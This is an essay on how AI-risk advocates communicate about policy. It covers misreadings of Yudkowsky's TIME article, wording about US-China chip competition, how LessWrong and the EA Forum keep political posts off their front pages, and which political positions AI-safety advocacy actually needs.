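Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that people from LessWrong would run into this problem when they began to talk about AI policy. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (Ngo, 2023) takes an example from moral philosophy. A philosopher can say that a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person, all else being equal, and colleagues will understand that she is only comparing two outcomes and doesn't want anybody to kill old people to save children. In a policy discussion, listeners may well hear the comparison as partial support for such killings unless she rules it out.

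Ngo claims that when a speaker says outcome X is worse than Y, a policy audience can reasonably infer that she favours bringing about Y to avoid X. For example, an AI researcher might tell a parliamentary committee that losing control of advanced AI would be worse than a recession. Almost everyone would agree, but newspapers could report the next day that she wants a recession.

She may have good reasons not to want one, even if she is right about which is worse. Ngo lists several, using a war as the lesser evil:

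- She may have a moral rule against starting wars, whatever they would prevent.
- Supporting one war may make other, worse wars more likely.
- People may have given her the power to start one only because they trusted her not to use it.
- Many others may disagree with her about the facts or have different values, and if everyone acted alone on their own judgement, all of them would be worse off.

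None of these reasons affects the comparison, so a philosopher can leave them out. People listening to a politician have to guess at them, because they are trying to work out what she would do with power.

Ngo sees both good and bad reasons for the way policy people listen. They avoid decoupled statements partly because opponents can easily attack such statements. But decoupling norms also make some kinds of manipulation easier. A speaker can build a stereotype out of true but unusual cases, or steer a debate towards hypothetical questions that embarrass the other side and then claim that he was "just asking". Ngo advises people to expect the policy world's norms, as they would expect a foreign language, and doesn't try to settle whether those norms are good.

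The advertising campaign against Representative Trahan over the Great American AI Act roughly fits his account. She had offered a trade, and her opponents presented it as support for one half of it. They may have understood her and left out the other half because that made a better advertisement, in which case clearer wording wouldn't have helped.

### The TIME article

Ngo posted his argument on 1 April 2023, within days of a good test case for it, Yudkowsky's (2023) TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Thousands of people had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied that the pause should be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track every GPU sold.

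Two sentences attracted most of the attention. In one, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the other, he said that diplomats should make explicit that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

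The reaction to the nuclear sentence fits Ngo's theory quite well. The sentence ranked two disasters, and many readers took it as a wish for the lesser one. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, reflected this reading. The headline almost follows from Yudkowsky's views, since he thought that developing such AI under present conditions would kill everyone. But it omits that belief, which explains his ranking, so readers who don't share it will think he prefers nuclear war to what they consider just a new computer program.

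The airstrike sentence is different because it was a recommendation. Readers who thought Yudkowsky supported bombing data centres in some circumstances understood him correctly. Futurism reported, fairly accurately, that he wanted "hell to pay" for anybody who broke the rules. Decoupling would not have removed the disagreement because, as one LessWrong reader suggested, most critics simply objected to how far Yudkowsky was prepared to go.

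Sympathetic readers misread the article too. On the EA Forum's page for *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one member approved of it as a call for "international treaties with teeth". Another, who had read it more carefully, pointed out that Yudkowsky had gone considerably further and proposed attacks on countries outside the agreement. The treaty reading is more comfortable because countries that sign a treaty have accepted its penalties.

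LessWrong members disagreed about why the nuclear sentence had been received so badly. One commenter on Ngo's post doubted that contextualizing was a norm at all. He thought most people can't hold two statements and the relation between them in their heads at once, so they hear "X would imply Y" as "X, and also Y". Readers who knew something about deterrence would see that a country may threaten a strike hoping never to carry it out. Yudkowsky would have had to briefly explain the international relations to everyone else. The commenter thought that would have been worthwhile here, but that a habit of simplifying everything would be "catastrophic", because nobody could then discuss a problem as hard as AI safety.

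Another member replied that better wording would have taken little effort. "Run some risk" could mean almost anything, and most smart people who spent five minutes looking for dangerous sentences would have found the ones about nuclear war. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky's sentence doesn't mention deterrence. A reader who infers deterrence is adding context, just like a reader who infers bloodlust, and a strictly decoupled reader would learn only that there was some risk of unstated size. This supports Davis's view that everyone uses context. Yudkowsky's admirers had more relevant context because they had read his other work.

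One critic put the chance of ruin from AI at about 1% and said that at this level nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged, but that at 50% or more they would all want to ban the technology. Someone replied that even 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research, though he didn't say that it justified airstrikes. They were having the argument the article should have started, about how likely the disaster is and what each probability would justify, but few newspaper readers got that far.

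### Careless talk about China

Statements that sound much duller can also cause trouble. In August 2023 the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reported that China had "made several efforts to preserve their chip access". It listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in the country's own chip industry. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (Sourbut, 2023) includes an email of complaint that Sourbut had sent the center. He thought this wording hid some truths, emphasized others and encouraged readers to think in terms of conflict.

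The newsletter's sentence was inaccurate in a way that should bother a decoupler, even though a decoupler could say that each item on the list was true. It treated "China" as one actor. Smugglers break the law for money, companies that buy chips under the limit are obeying the law, and investment in a national industry is ordinary government policy. By combining them, the newsletter made legal purchases look like part of a national plot. A contextualizer could also object that the sentence would help people who wanted an arms race.

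The center agreed that its use of "China" was ambiguous, said it should have been more specific about who was doing what, and changed the text. The two sides did not need to agree on whether writers are responsible for arms races, because the more precise sentence was better by both sides' standards. An objector who can find an inaccuracy like this will usually do better to raise it before the harm.

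Sourbut's worry has some basis, because people with something to gain do use talk of a race with China. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes industry and national security figures using the "AI race" to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Both companies won large defense contracts in the same period. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a speaker named Edelman says that both countries exploit the idea of a race, the United States more than China. An issue of the newsletter ChinAI also criticizes an AI safety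 company, calling Anthropic's view of the competition "dogma".

None of this shows that Wang's figure was wrong, since a true claim can also help sell software. Listeners should treat his contracts like a manufacturer's payment for a drug trial, as a reason to check the figure and not a substitute for checking it. The same goes for people who want a treaty with China and would find it convenient if there were no race.

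A fact about China also doesn't settle what American policy should be. Even if Chinese companies are trying to build AI that surpasses humans, they may not succeed soon, the United States may not be able to get there first by racing, and getting there first may not be safe. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A critic on the EA Forum objected that the commission had given no real evidence that China was racing to build such a system. Someone with that evidence could still have opposed the programme, because a race might leave neither country enough time to make its systems safe.

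### What a speaker can do

Speakers can make some misreadings less likely. The researcher who told the committee that losing control of AI would be worse than a recession could add that she isn't proposing to cause a recession. She could also say what she does propose, such as safety tests before release, because people tend to assume the worst proposal that fits what they've heard. Disclaimers work best when they name a specific action that listeners might otherwise think the speaker supports. Ngo notes that governments can publicly discuss the lawful use of force against other countries, while calls for violence by individuals are rightly taboo. Yudkowsky could therefore have written that he wanted governments to enforce the ban and that no private person should attack a data centre.

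A disclaimer takes up space, and a newspaper may cut it and keep the rest. It can also put the idea it disclaims into people's heads, and if most speakers add one, listeners may become suspicious of those who don't. It doesn't always work, as Dawkins found, and it doesn't help when the speaker holds the position in question. Yudkowsky could have ruled out private violence, but not airstrikes, because he was in favour of them.

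Another precaution is to keep conditional claims apart from recommendations. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny could still accept that "if AI is likely to kill everyone, governments should be ready to enforce a ban by force." Recommending that governments be ready to do this also requires the claim that the danger is large. If a writer puts all of this into one sentence, readers may remember only the end. She can instead give each claim its own sentence, say how likely she thinks the condition is, and only then say what she wants done. Her opponents can then say which part they reject, as the LessWrong critic did when he put the risk at 1%.

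The result is less stirring. Yudkowsky wrote that policymakers would accept so large a demand only if they realized that their own children were going to die, and a series of careful conditionals would probably not have made them feel that. Stating a probability also exposes the speaker to attack from people who think it is too high or too low. And if the commenter was right about how much people can keep in mind, some readers will forget the "if" however she arranges the sentences.

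The speaker can also choose where to say something. One commenter on Ngo's post advised people to work on hard problems where readers follow long arguments, and to give everyone else a simpler version. The commenter also warned against telling a large, inattentive audience something that is only a small edit away from a crazy claim, because people are likely to hear the crazy claim. The researcher could discuss wars, recessions and other lesser evils with colleagues, and tell the committee only what she had concluded and why.

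But LessWrong and the EA Forum are public, and a journalist can quote a forum post as easily as a magazine article. If the researcher moves to a private group, she will lose the critics most likely to notice her mistakes, including people who know how politicians listen. She must also be willing to defend the simple version in front of her colleagues. If she tells the committee she wants modest safety tests but tells her friends she wants to shut the industry down, the committee will have good reason to care about the context when it finds out.

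## How forums limit political discussion

A forum's moderators can limit political discussion without banning it, by changing who sees it. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum both let members write about elections and parties, but they keep most of these posts off the front page, so readers seldom see them unless they look for them.

### LessWrong's front page

Moderators sort LessWrong posts into front-page posts and personal blog posts. A front-page post has to be relevant to the site's main interests, "timeless" (not about recent events), and aimed at explaining rather than persuading. A personal blog post can be about almost anything, including divisive subjects. Pace explained in *About LessWrong 2.0* that when a post fits the guidelines, the moderators promote it and moderate its comments more actively. They may also "curate" it, which brings it many more readers.

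By default, the list of latest posts on the home page leaves out personal blog posts. Readers can still find them by changing this setting, looking at the page of all posts, or visiting the author's profile. Comments on personal posts also appear in a feed of recent discussion, but moderators sometimes hide a thread from the feed if it is becoming especially controversial or political. Moderators also email curated posts to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically open the email. Only front-page posts can be curated, so a political post has almost no chance of reaching these people.

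A moderator explained in *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction* that the reason is that users should have a well-defined place where they don't expect to run into politics or the community's internal quarrels. The moderator contrasted this with a Facebook wall, where tribal conflict may immediately follow an interesting discussion. LessWrong also advises newcomers who joined to argue about a recent event to start with other topics until they have a better feel for how people talk on the site.

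The moderators have disagreed about whether politics is itself a reason to keep a post off the front page. At one point Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, and his colleague Ruby were inclined to allow political posts that were timeless, meaning the author could show that the question would still matter in ten years. Raemon wanted to keep the rule against politics alongside the timelessness requirement. He thought newcomers who found a political thread on the front page predictably made it worse. The current guide requires timelessness but also says that divisive topics generally stay off the front page, so a moderator can still use either test.

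The same criteria apply to posts about AI policy. AI is one of the site's main interests, so these posts will usually be relevant enough, and whether they qualify will depend on the other two conditions. An explanation of why auditors might be lenient with the AI companies that pay them should qualify. A report on this week's Senate vote or an appeal to readers to phone their senators probably shouldn't.

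### The Effective Altruism Forum's policy

The EA Forum's moderators set out their policy on politics during an American presidential campaign. They wrote that partisan discussion tends to polarize public forums, takes up a lot of a community's attention, and can lead to heated arguments. They didn't plan to prohibit anything for being political, but they would leave two kinds of post in a "Personal Blog" category. The first is posts for or against a political candidate, including neutral requests for opinions about a candidate, since the answers would mostly be advocacy. The second is posts on policies with only a tenuous connection to the movement's main causes, such as a candidate's position on gun rights.

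Posts about policies directly connected to those causes or about general methods for evaluating any candidate can go on the front page. According to the EA Forum's guide to its norms, Personal Blog posts don't appear on the front page by default.

The two sites would probably treat these invented posts as follows:

| Post | LessWrong | Effective Altruism Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Why auditors may go easy on AI companies that pay them | Front page | Front page |
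| What the Senate did this week about an AI bill | Personal blog, because it is news | Front page, because AI is a main cause |
| Vote for the senator who wrote the AI bill | Personal blog | Personal blog |
| What that senator thinks about guns | Personal blog | Personal blog |

One reader of the EA Forum's policy objected that the moderators had not listed the "main" causes or said how weak a connection had to be to count as "tenuous". For example, some people think that farm animals can't be protected under capitalism, and they would consider a post on economic policy directly relevant to animal welfare.

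The moderators also reserved the right to make exceptions. They joked that if the candidate of the "Destroy Human Civilization" party were leading the polls in a country with nuclear weapons, they would put a post about stopping him on the front page. This leaves a weakness in the policy, because somebody who believes a real candidate's approach to AI could lead to extinction will think the exception already applies, and the moderators would have to judge the candidate in order to refuse.

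A member tested the policy before the American election of November 2024 with a post comparing the two main candidates on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people outside the United States. He concluded that one was much better and urged Americans to vote accordingly. After about an hour, the post had 23 points of karma, the site's vote score. Moderators then moved it to Personal Blog, where it began to get less attention. He objected in *Politics and the EA Forum* (2024), arguing that the election would affect the movement's causes more than any other event that year and asking who could discuss it rationally if effective altruists couldn't.

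Some members agreed with him that the Forum had a double standard. Moderators had left long, angry threads on the front page about Nonlinear, a small organisation in the movement whose former staff had accused it of mistreating them. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed in *Politics and the EA Forum* that this was inconsistent, but wanted the moderators to make community drama less visible too. Another member defended the difference because he thought only this community could deal with disputes like the one about Nonlinear, whereas people can read about presidential candidates anywhere. He added that the Forum's partisan posts would nearly all favour one side, and that the movement has to work with whoever wins.

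One member wanted to rely on votes instead of moderators. Nanda didn't trust votes for this, because people often upvote posts they feel strongly about, including out of righteous anger. Votes have also given different results at different times. *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds* (2020) followed an earlier post by the same author about helping the Democrats in that year's election. Readers voted that post down almost to zero within twelve hours, and the author withdrew it. Four years later, a partisan post was doing well until the moderators stepped in.

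### The Covid exception

In the spring of 2020, LessWrong's moderators openly broke their own rules by encouraging posts about the coronavirus. Members used the site to work out what was happening and how to protect themselves, but many readers later complained. One moderator recalled that it had become difficult to talk about anything else. He also thought that online communities are easily drawn into following the news, usually at the expense of intellectual progress. The moderators added a way to filter out coronavirus posts, and in May they largely stopped promoting them.

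The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz kept writing long updates about the pandemic. The moderators put one on the front page in October and regularly promoted his updates from December. They also curated two of his posts, one on safety precautions and one on a new strain of the virus. Other writers' posts about Covid news mostly stayed off the front page.

Mowshowitz's updates were about current events, and some were also political in the ordinary sense. He called Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, the "second-worst person", and he wanted to abolish or at least radically reform the World Health Organization. In the discussion under *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, Habryka wrote that the updates were "definitely violating the frontpage guidelines" and that the moderators were making an explicit exception.

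The moderators gave two main reasons for promoting the updates. First, they thought many members had no good source of information about the pandemic. One moderator was worried about members' health and safety, and considered the updates honest, readable and trustworthy. Second, Habryka wanted a simple rule that would keep out most Covid news. The updates were by far the most popular and comprehensive posts of their kind, so by promoting them and little else, the moderators could give people basic guidance without filling the front page.

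A member from outside the United States asked why level-headed posts about Covid had to stay off the front page while more heated ones by Mowshowitz were allowed there. He didn't mind posts with political implications, and pointed out that AI safety has them too, but he disliked seeing rules "applied to everybody except the gold-star club members". He thought that by curating Mowshowitz's posts, LessWrong seemed to endorse the political demands in them, such as dissolving the WHO. He also doubted that the exception was necessary, because people who trusted Mowshowitz would usually find his updates anyway, and promoting them would mainly change how the site looked to outsiders.

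He seems to have been wrong about the last point. The moderators had heard from longstanding members who hadn't known about the updates and wished they had seen them. During this discussion, another reader was surprised to learn that the site had a button for showing personal posts. He eventually found it on the right of the screen, where it looked just like the topic buttons. If regular users didn't know about the button, the moderators were hiding personal posts more thoroughly than they had intended.

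The complaint about favouritism is harder to answer. One reader defended the updates because they divided people who wanted emergency action from people who wanted business as usual, which isn't the ordinary division between left and right. But a writer can be unfair to a mayor without helping either party. The health information was a good reason to promote the updates, and it didn't depend on the insult to de Blasio. The moderators knew this, and had persuaded Mowshowitz to tone down or remove some of the worst material. One of them estimated that it was ten times easier for him to write in his usual style than to make the same points neutrally, and feared that strict enforcement would put an end to the updates. They were probably right to accept some bad manners in return for useful advice during an epidemic, but they could have offered the same bargain to anyone who wrote a careful weekly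 summary.

The moderator who made the estimate was unhappy with the arrangement and wanted a system that relied less on judgement. He suggested three alternatives:

- Stop hiding personal posts, but rank them as if they had 50 fewer points of karma.
- Make the button for showing personal posts much easier to notice.
- Rebuild the whole system in some stranger way that he hadn't worked out yet.

Under the first, the site would rank a personal post with 80 points like a front-page post with 30. Posts that could reliably attract 75 points or more would be visible to everyone, so Mowshowitz would not have needed special permission. The moderators could also have enforced the written criteria more consistently, because a post that failed those criteria would no longer disappear from view.

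This would have treated authors more equally in principle, but well-known writers start with many more readers and would have met the requirement more easily. It would also have let through the political posts that excited people most. Nanda's objection to karma applies here, and so do Scott Alexander's figures for his own blog, where the angriest political posts had the most readers. The second suggestion avoids both problems by leaving the choice to each reader, and it requires only some page design work from the moderators. The moderators later planned something like the first suggestion for a different purpose. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* describes a plan to give posts about rationality extra karma by default, so that posts about AI wouldn't crowd them out.

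### Moving the argument to another site

Moderators can also send political discussion somewhere else. Readers of Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, had a forum on Reddit, where the moderators confined arguments about race, gender and party politics to a weekly "culture war" thread. The thread drew thousands of comments in a typical week.

In February 2019 the thread moved to a separate forum, The Motte, at Alexander's request. He explained why in *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019). Critics had picked out the worst comments and treated them as typical of the thread, and then as his own opinions. In his survey of participants, about 7% identified as alt-right. Some people told his friends to drop him. One phoned the clinic where he worked as a psychiatrist, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired.

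The weekly thread protected the rest of the forum from political arguments, but it still carried the name of Alexander's blog, so people could still blame him for what was said there. Moving it to The Motte gave the arguments a different name and made other people responsible for them. But readers who came for his essays on medicine or statistics were then less likely to find a political discussion and correct somebody. The Motte had to attract its own members, and a forum devoted to the culture war mostly attracts people who want to argue about it. In 2022 it left Reddit for its own website, partly because its moderators feared that Reddit would restrict what members could say. This gave them more control, but newcomers browsing Reddit would no longer come across it.

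LessWrong lets people post about politics on personal blogs within the site, where the people who comment may also write about statistics or AI. But the address of each post still begins with LessWrong's name. The moderators have noticed that people who follow a link from Reddit to one odd post often don't know how it relates to the rest of the site, and have considered labelling such posts as unrepresentative.

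People have also suggested a separate forum for AI policy. One commenter in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* thought that policy specialists were reluctant to write on LessWrong because its style didn't suit them and because hostile readers could use their presence there against them. Another feared that policy specialists on a separate site would get the technical problems wrong, with nobody to correct them. This is a more serious drawback than The Motte's separation from a blog, since a rule for AI companies can fail if the people who write it misunderstand how the systems work. As a partial remedy, the same commenter suggested that technical people comment on the policy forum too.

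### Does a quiet norm hide important subjects?

Limits on political discussion may also make a community miss things it needs to know. *Politics is an EA blindspot* (August 2025) makes this argument against nonpartisan norms on the EA Forum, in prominent members' public statements and in funding decisions. The author thinks politicians are probably the most important individual actors in AI governance, yet finds almost no public discussion of them in the effective altruism movement.

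According to the author, silence about politics misleads people because effective altruists tend to defer to senior figures. If nobody senior writes about it, newcomers may conclude that it doesn't matter much, or that the movement is foolish for ignoring it. Organisations that do analyse politics don't publish their work, so others can't build on it or correct it. Researchers also struggle to get funding for political work, partly because many donors can give only to nonpartisan charities. The author's main example is the deep cuts that DOGE, the cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, made to American foreign aid in 2025. The author says these cuts were probably the decade's biggest event in global health and surprised most of the community.

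The author thinks most of the community should stay largely nonpartisan, but that a few people should analyse politics openly and name names, without claiming to speak for the movement. The author also wants advocates inside both parties, and suggests that forums and conferences make clear that people avoid partisan talk there because of the rules, not because politics is unimportant.

Several readers doubted that more discussion would have changed anything. One asked how anybody could have stopped the DOGE cuts. He thought friendlier members of Congress would have achieved almost nothing unless they had been willing to risk their careers for foreign aid. A defender of the post replied that the cuts had been partly predictable. After an hour or two of research in September 2024, they had estimated that electing Kamala Harris would mean about $16 billion more in international aid over her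 term. Knowing this, people could have worked for her election, or made plans to keep parts of PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, running through large cuts.

Critics answered that the movement couldn't have defeated Donald Trump even with all its resources, and that trying would have antagonised him. The $16 billion figure can't settle this without an estimate of how much a donation would shift the odds. A donation that raised Harris's chance of winning by one in 100,000 would be worth $160,000 in expected aid, but one that raised it by one in ten million would be worth $1,600. The suggestion about planning is easier to defend, because charities can prepare for a loss of funding without taking sides in an election.

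Other readers questioned whether the blindspot exists. One recalled that the movement's leading funder had been among the ten largest donors in the 2024 elections. Another thought that many effective altruists work on politics but don't write about it on the Forum, because the movement's name is toxic in many circles. If so, the movement's leaders may know a good deal about politics while ordinary members know little. That secrecy would support the author's complaint that outsiders can't check or build on the analysis.

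The replies also showed what the moderators feared. One commenter wrote that nobody could coherently be both an effective altruist and a Trump supporter. Another proposed balancing how much each party's supporters posted, so that if 80% of members supported one party and 20% the other, the minority would post four times as often. A third imagined a quota under which members could not argue for one side until the other had posted enough. He noted that if AI, animal welfare and global health all became partisan, the quota would have to cover nearly everything on the Forum.

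The Forum's written policy allows more political discussion than the author found there. An analysis of how the new administration might cut foreign aid would have been eligible for the front page, because it was directly connected to one of the movement's main causes, as long as it didn't tell people how to vote. Fear of antagonising politicians, limited funding and a general distaste for politics explain why so few people wrote one better than the moderators' rule does. Promoting endorsements of candidates would do little about any of these. The moderators could ask members for political forecasts that don't endorse anyone and, as the author suggested, explain the policy where newcomers will see it.

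### What anyone has measured

In 2025 a LessWrong member posted the question *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*. Someone replied with a spreadsheet of posts labelled "AI", counting 34% as clearly relevant to governance and another 12% as possibly relevant. The questioner counted only 12 to 15% from the same titles, because she included only posts that seemed to be mainly about policy, while he included anything that bore on it. Her percentages came from four clear cases and one doubtful one, so the sample had only about 33 posts. Both counts measure what people submitted, not how many readers saw it.

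LessWrong also publishes a log of deleted comments and restrictions on users. Readers can use it to check on the moderators, but they would learn little about the front-page rules by counting deletions, because a post that the moderators decline to promote stays on the site.

No one seems to have measured whether either forum's rules improve discussion. A member who wanted the EA Forum to loosen its policy pointed out that political threads there had mostly been civil. Another thought they were civil because of the policy, and that more political threads would attract outsiders looking for a fight. The civility of past threads is consistent with both views. Two members separately suggested letting political posts appear on the front page for a trial period, and one argued that the moderators could easily tighten the rules again if it went badly. The trial would be more informative if the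 moderators chose at random which borderline posts to promote, and asked people who didn't know where each post had appeared to judge the comments. It still wouldn't measure slower effects, such as who joins or leaves a forum after seeing politics on its front page.

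## Which political questions belong to AI risk?

The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators have to decide which political questions AI risk involves before they can apply their front-page rule. Advocates face the same decision whenever they speak in public. Asking a government to regulate AI companies is a political act, but an advocate can do it without giving her views on immigration.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* bases its argument on this difference. It calls the politics that AI safety can't avoid "load-bearing", including regulating computing power, controlling exports, making rich companies liable for harm and signing treaties with rival countries. It calls everything else "hobby politics", such as opinions on the Middle East, feminism or whether San Francisco should build more housing. Plainer terms are "necessary politics" for the political questions that reducing AI risk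 raises, and "attached causes" for positions that advocates voice alongside AI risk but don't need for their case.

According to the author, attached causes are expensive because advocates share their credibility. Suppose a Republican senator's aide reads an AI researcher's posts about abortion and decides that she is an activist for the other side. He may then pay less attention to the next researcher who phones, even if that one has never posted about abortion. The author proposes three rules:

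- AI safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan. They shouldn't endorse candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, or take positions on anything else.
- The more public someone's role in AI safety, the more she should keep her other causes to herself.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on the left and the right, because universal values didn't keep climate change bipartisan.

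One reader applied the argument to two activists. He thought Greta Thunberg seemed to have dropped climate change for other causes. But Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, posts about nearly everything, and the reader had never doubted that Stallman takes climate change seriously. The author replied that Stallman had repeatedly hurt his own causes by communicating badly, and that each unrelated opinion drives away some people who don't already agree. Neither had measured this effect. The harm probably depends on the audience, since a regular reader of Stallman's site knows much more about him than a senator's aide does.

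Another reader wanted AI safety to join the left, which already opposes building AI. The author answered that many people on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, so they reject AI safety's main premise. He also named Republicans who worry about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

### A test for attached causes

One way to identify an attached cause is to ask whether the case for reducing AI risk would be weaker without it. That case consists of reasons to think advanced AI is dangerous and proposals to make it less so. For example, a plan for catching dangerous models may depend on governments being able to inspect the largest ones, but no part of the case depends on San Francisco building more housing.

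The test applies to individual positions, not whole subjects. Someone who wants foreign safety researchers to get visas faster has to take that one position on immigration, but she doesn't need a view on how many refugees her country should accept.

"Weaker" also has to mean less well justified, not less popular, because otherwise every popular cause would pass. A campaigner in a farming district might win votes for AI regulation by also promising higher crop subsidies, but the subsidies wouldn't give anybody a reason to think that AI is dangerous or that regulation would help.

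An advocate can connect almost anything to AI risk with a long enough chain of causes. For example, she could argue that high rents keep safety researchers out of San Francisco. Suppose a new zoning law has a 50% chance of lowering rents noticeably, lower rents would then have a 20% chance of attracting more researchers, and their work would have a 10% chance of making a difference. The whole chain has only a 1% chance of holding, and safety institutes could pay their staff more instead. To count as necessary, a position should have a reasonably large effect that advocates can't get in a less divisive way.

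Most subjects contain positions of both kinds:

| Subject | The case may need this | The case can do without this |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Governments should keep enough human staff to run essential services without AI | Unemployed people should get a basic income |
| Concentration of power | No small group should control the most powerful AI without outside checks | Billionaires should pay more tax |
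| Military use | AI should not be able to launch nuclear weapons | The country should spend less on defence |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Outsiders should be able to test what a model has learned | Applicants should be able to sue over biased hiring software |
| Data centres | Governments should know where the largest ones are | Data centres should use less water |
| Rivalry with China | Both countries need AI rules that each can verify | The United States should lower its tariffs |

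### Where informed people disagree

People who know the subject well would dispute parts of this table, often because they expect AI to go wrong in different ways. Someone who fears that an AI system will suddenly escape its makers' control can leave unemployment out of AI risk. Others may see job loss as part of how the disaster happens, because they expect people to lose control gradually as companies and governments need fewer human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The two sides disagree about whether people who can no longer threaten to strike could still influence a government.

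Campaigners may also want to talk about jobs to attract more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can draw only a limited number of people, and that the movement needs a coalition with broader appeal. That may be a good reason to work with trade unions, but it isn't evidence that unemployment could end in extinction.

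The reader who favoured joining the left expects AI to kill everyone, but thinks it will probably produce a dictatorship first. They worry that laws and treaties restricting AI to a few powerful people would help would-be dictators. An advocate who mainly fears that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons may want those same restrictions. Although the two positions support opposite laws, both pass the test, because it can only show which disputes are relevant.

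People also disagree about military use of AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that researchers count autonomous warfare among the catastrophic risks. One advocate might therefore want AI companies to refuse military contracts. Another might accept the danger but want careful companies to take the contracts, since the army might otherwise buy from careless ones.

Someone who wants to slow AI down may welcome any delay to a data centre, including one that neighbours win by complaining about water. Whether the delay reduces AI risk depends on whether the company gives up or builds elsewhere. Advocates should also be honest about their reasons, and not cite water if they would still oppose a data centre that used none.

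The essay treats export controls as a political question that discussions of AI risk can't avoid, but people who worry about AI risk can disagree about them. Restricting chip sales to China might give American companies enough of a lead to spend time on safety, or it might convince the Chinese government that any treaty is a trick. One reader of the essay predicted that AI safety would split between nationalists and internationalists, which would not follow the usual party lines.

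### Who draws the line

Discrimination is the hardest case. A bank's software that unfairly refuses loans to black applicants does serious harm, but the argument about extinction is just as strong without that example. Critics can reply that the test excludes discrimination only because somebody has already defined AI risk as extinction or loss of control, and that choosing this definition was political. They can add that the definition lets people who worry about extinction discuss their concern but requires people who face discrimination to leave theirs out.

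Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that how a field is defined influences who works together, which research gets priority and which experts governments consult. They would count any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A language model may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, so they think it makes little sense to assign these problems to different fields. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, add that using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased police software isn't a safety matter for the people it harms.

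Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro on *Whose Safety?*, which argues that the definition determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

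The way the papers were classified helps explain these figures. The models had to put each paper in a single category, and their instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper on racial bias would usually have counted as ethics, whatever its authors called it. Silva's evidence from AI companies avoids this problem. Many companies publish frameworks that list which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these frameworks have no similar trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it.

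Some present harms may pass the test even under the narrow definition. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political effects could make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated lies made people distrust health officials, a severe pandemic could kill more of them. The paper leaves it to later work to estimate how likely such connections are, so an advocate who relies on one would have to estimate its likelihood herself.

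The critics are right that no neutral authority drew the line. But a group can choose a narrow subject without insulting anybody, just as a cancer charity doesn't imply that heart disease is unimportant. The group should describe itself accurately, and if a government asks for advice on all the harms of AI, it should tell the government to consult other experts too. Some prominent people have gone further and ranked the harms. Silva quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as calling AI that surpasses humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", and people who study discrimination had good reason to argue back.

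Under the broader definition, work on catastrophes might lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would no longer get priority automatically, but would keep it if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it wouldn't, whereas someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would expect it to prevent far more. Their proposal concerns research and expert advice, so a group campaigning for a treaty could accept it and still take no position on hiring software.

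### Does talk of extinction distract people?

At the Munk Debate, Melanie Mitchell complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Critics from AI ethics often make the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, extinction is the distracting cause, and advocates who talk only about extinction make the problem worse.

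In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about AI's present harms. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, or saw none. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In one experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In the larger experiment that followed, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. All groups worried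 most about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

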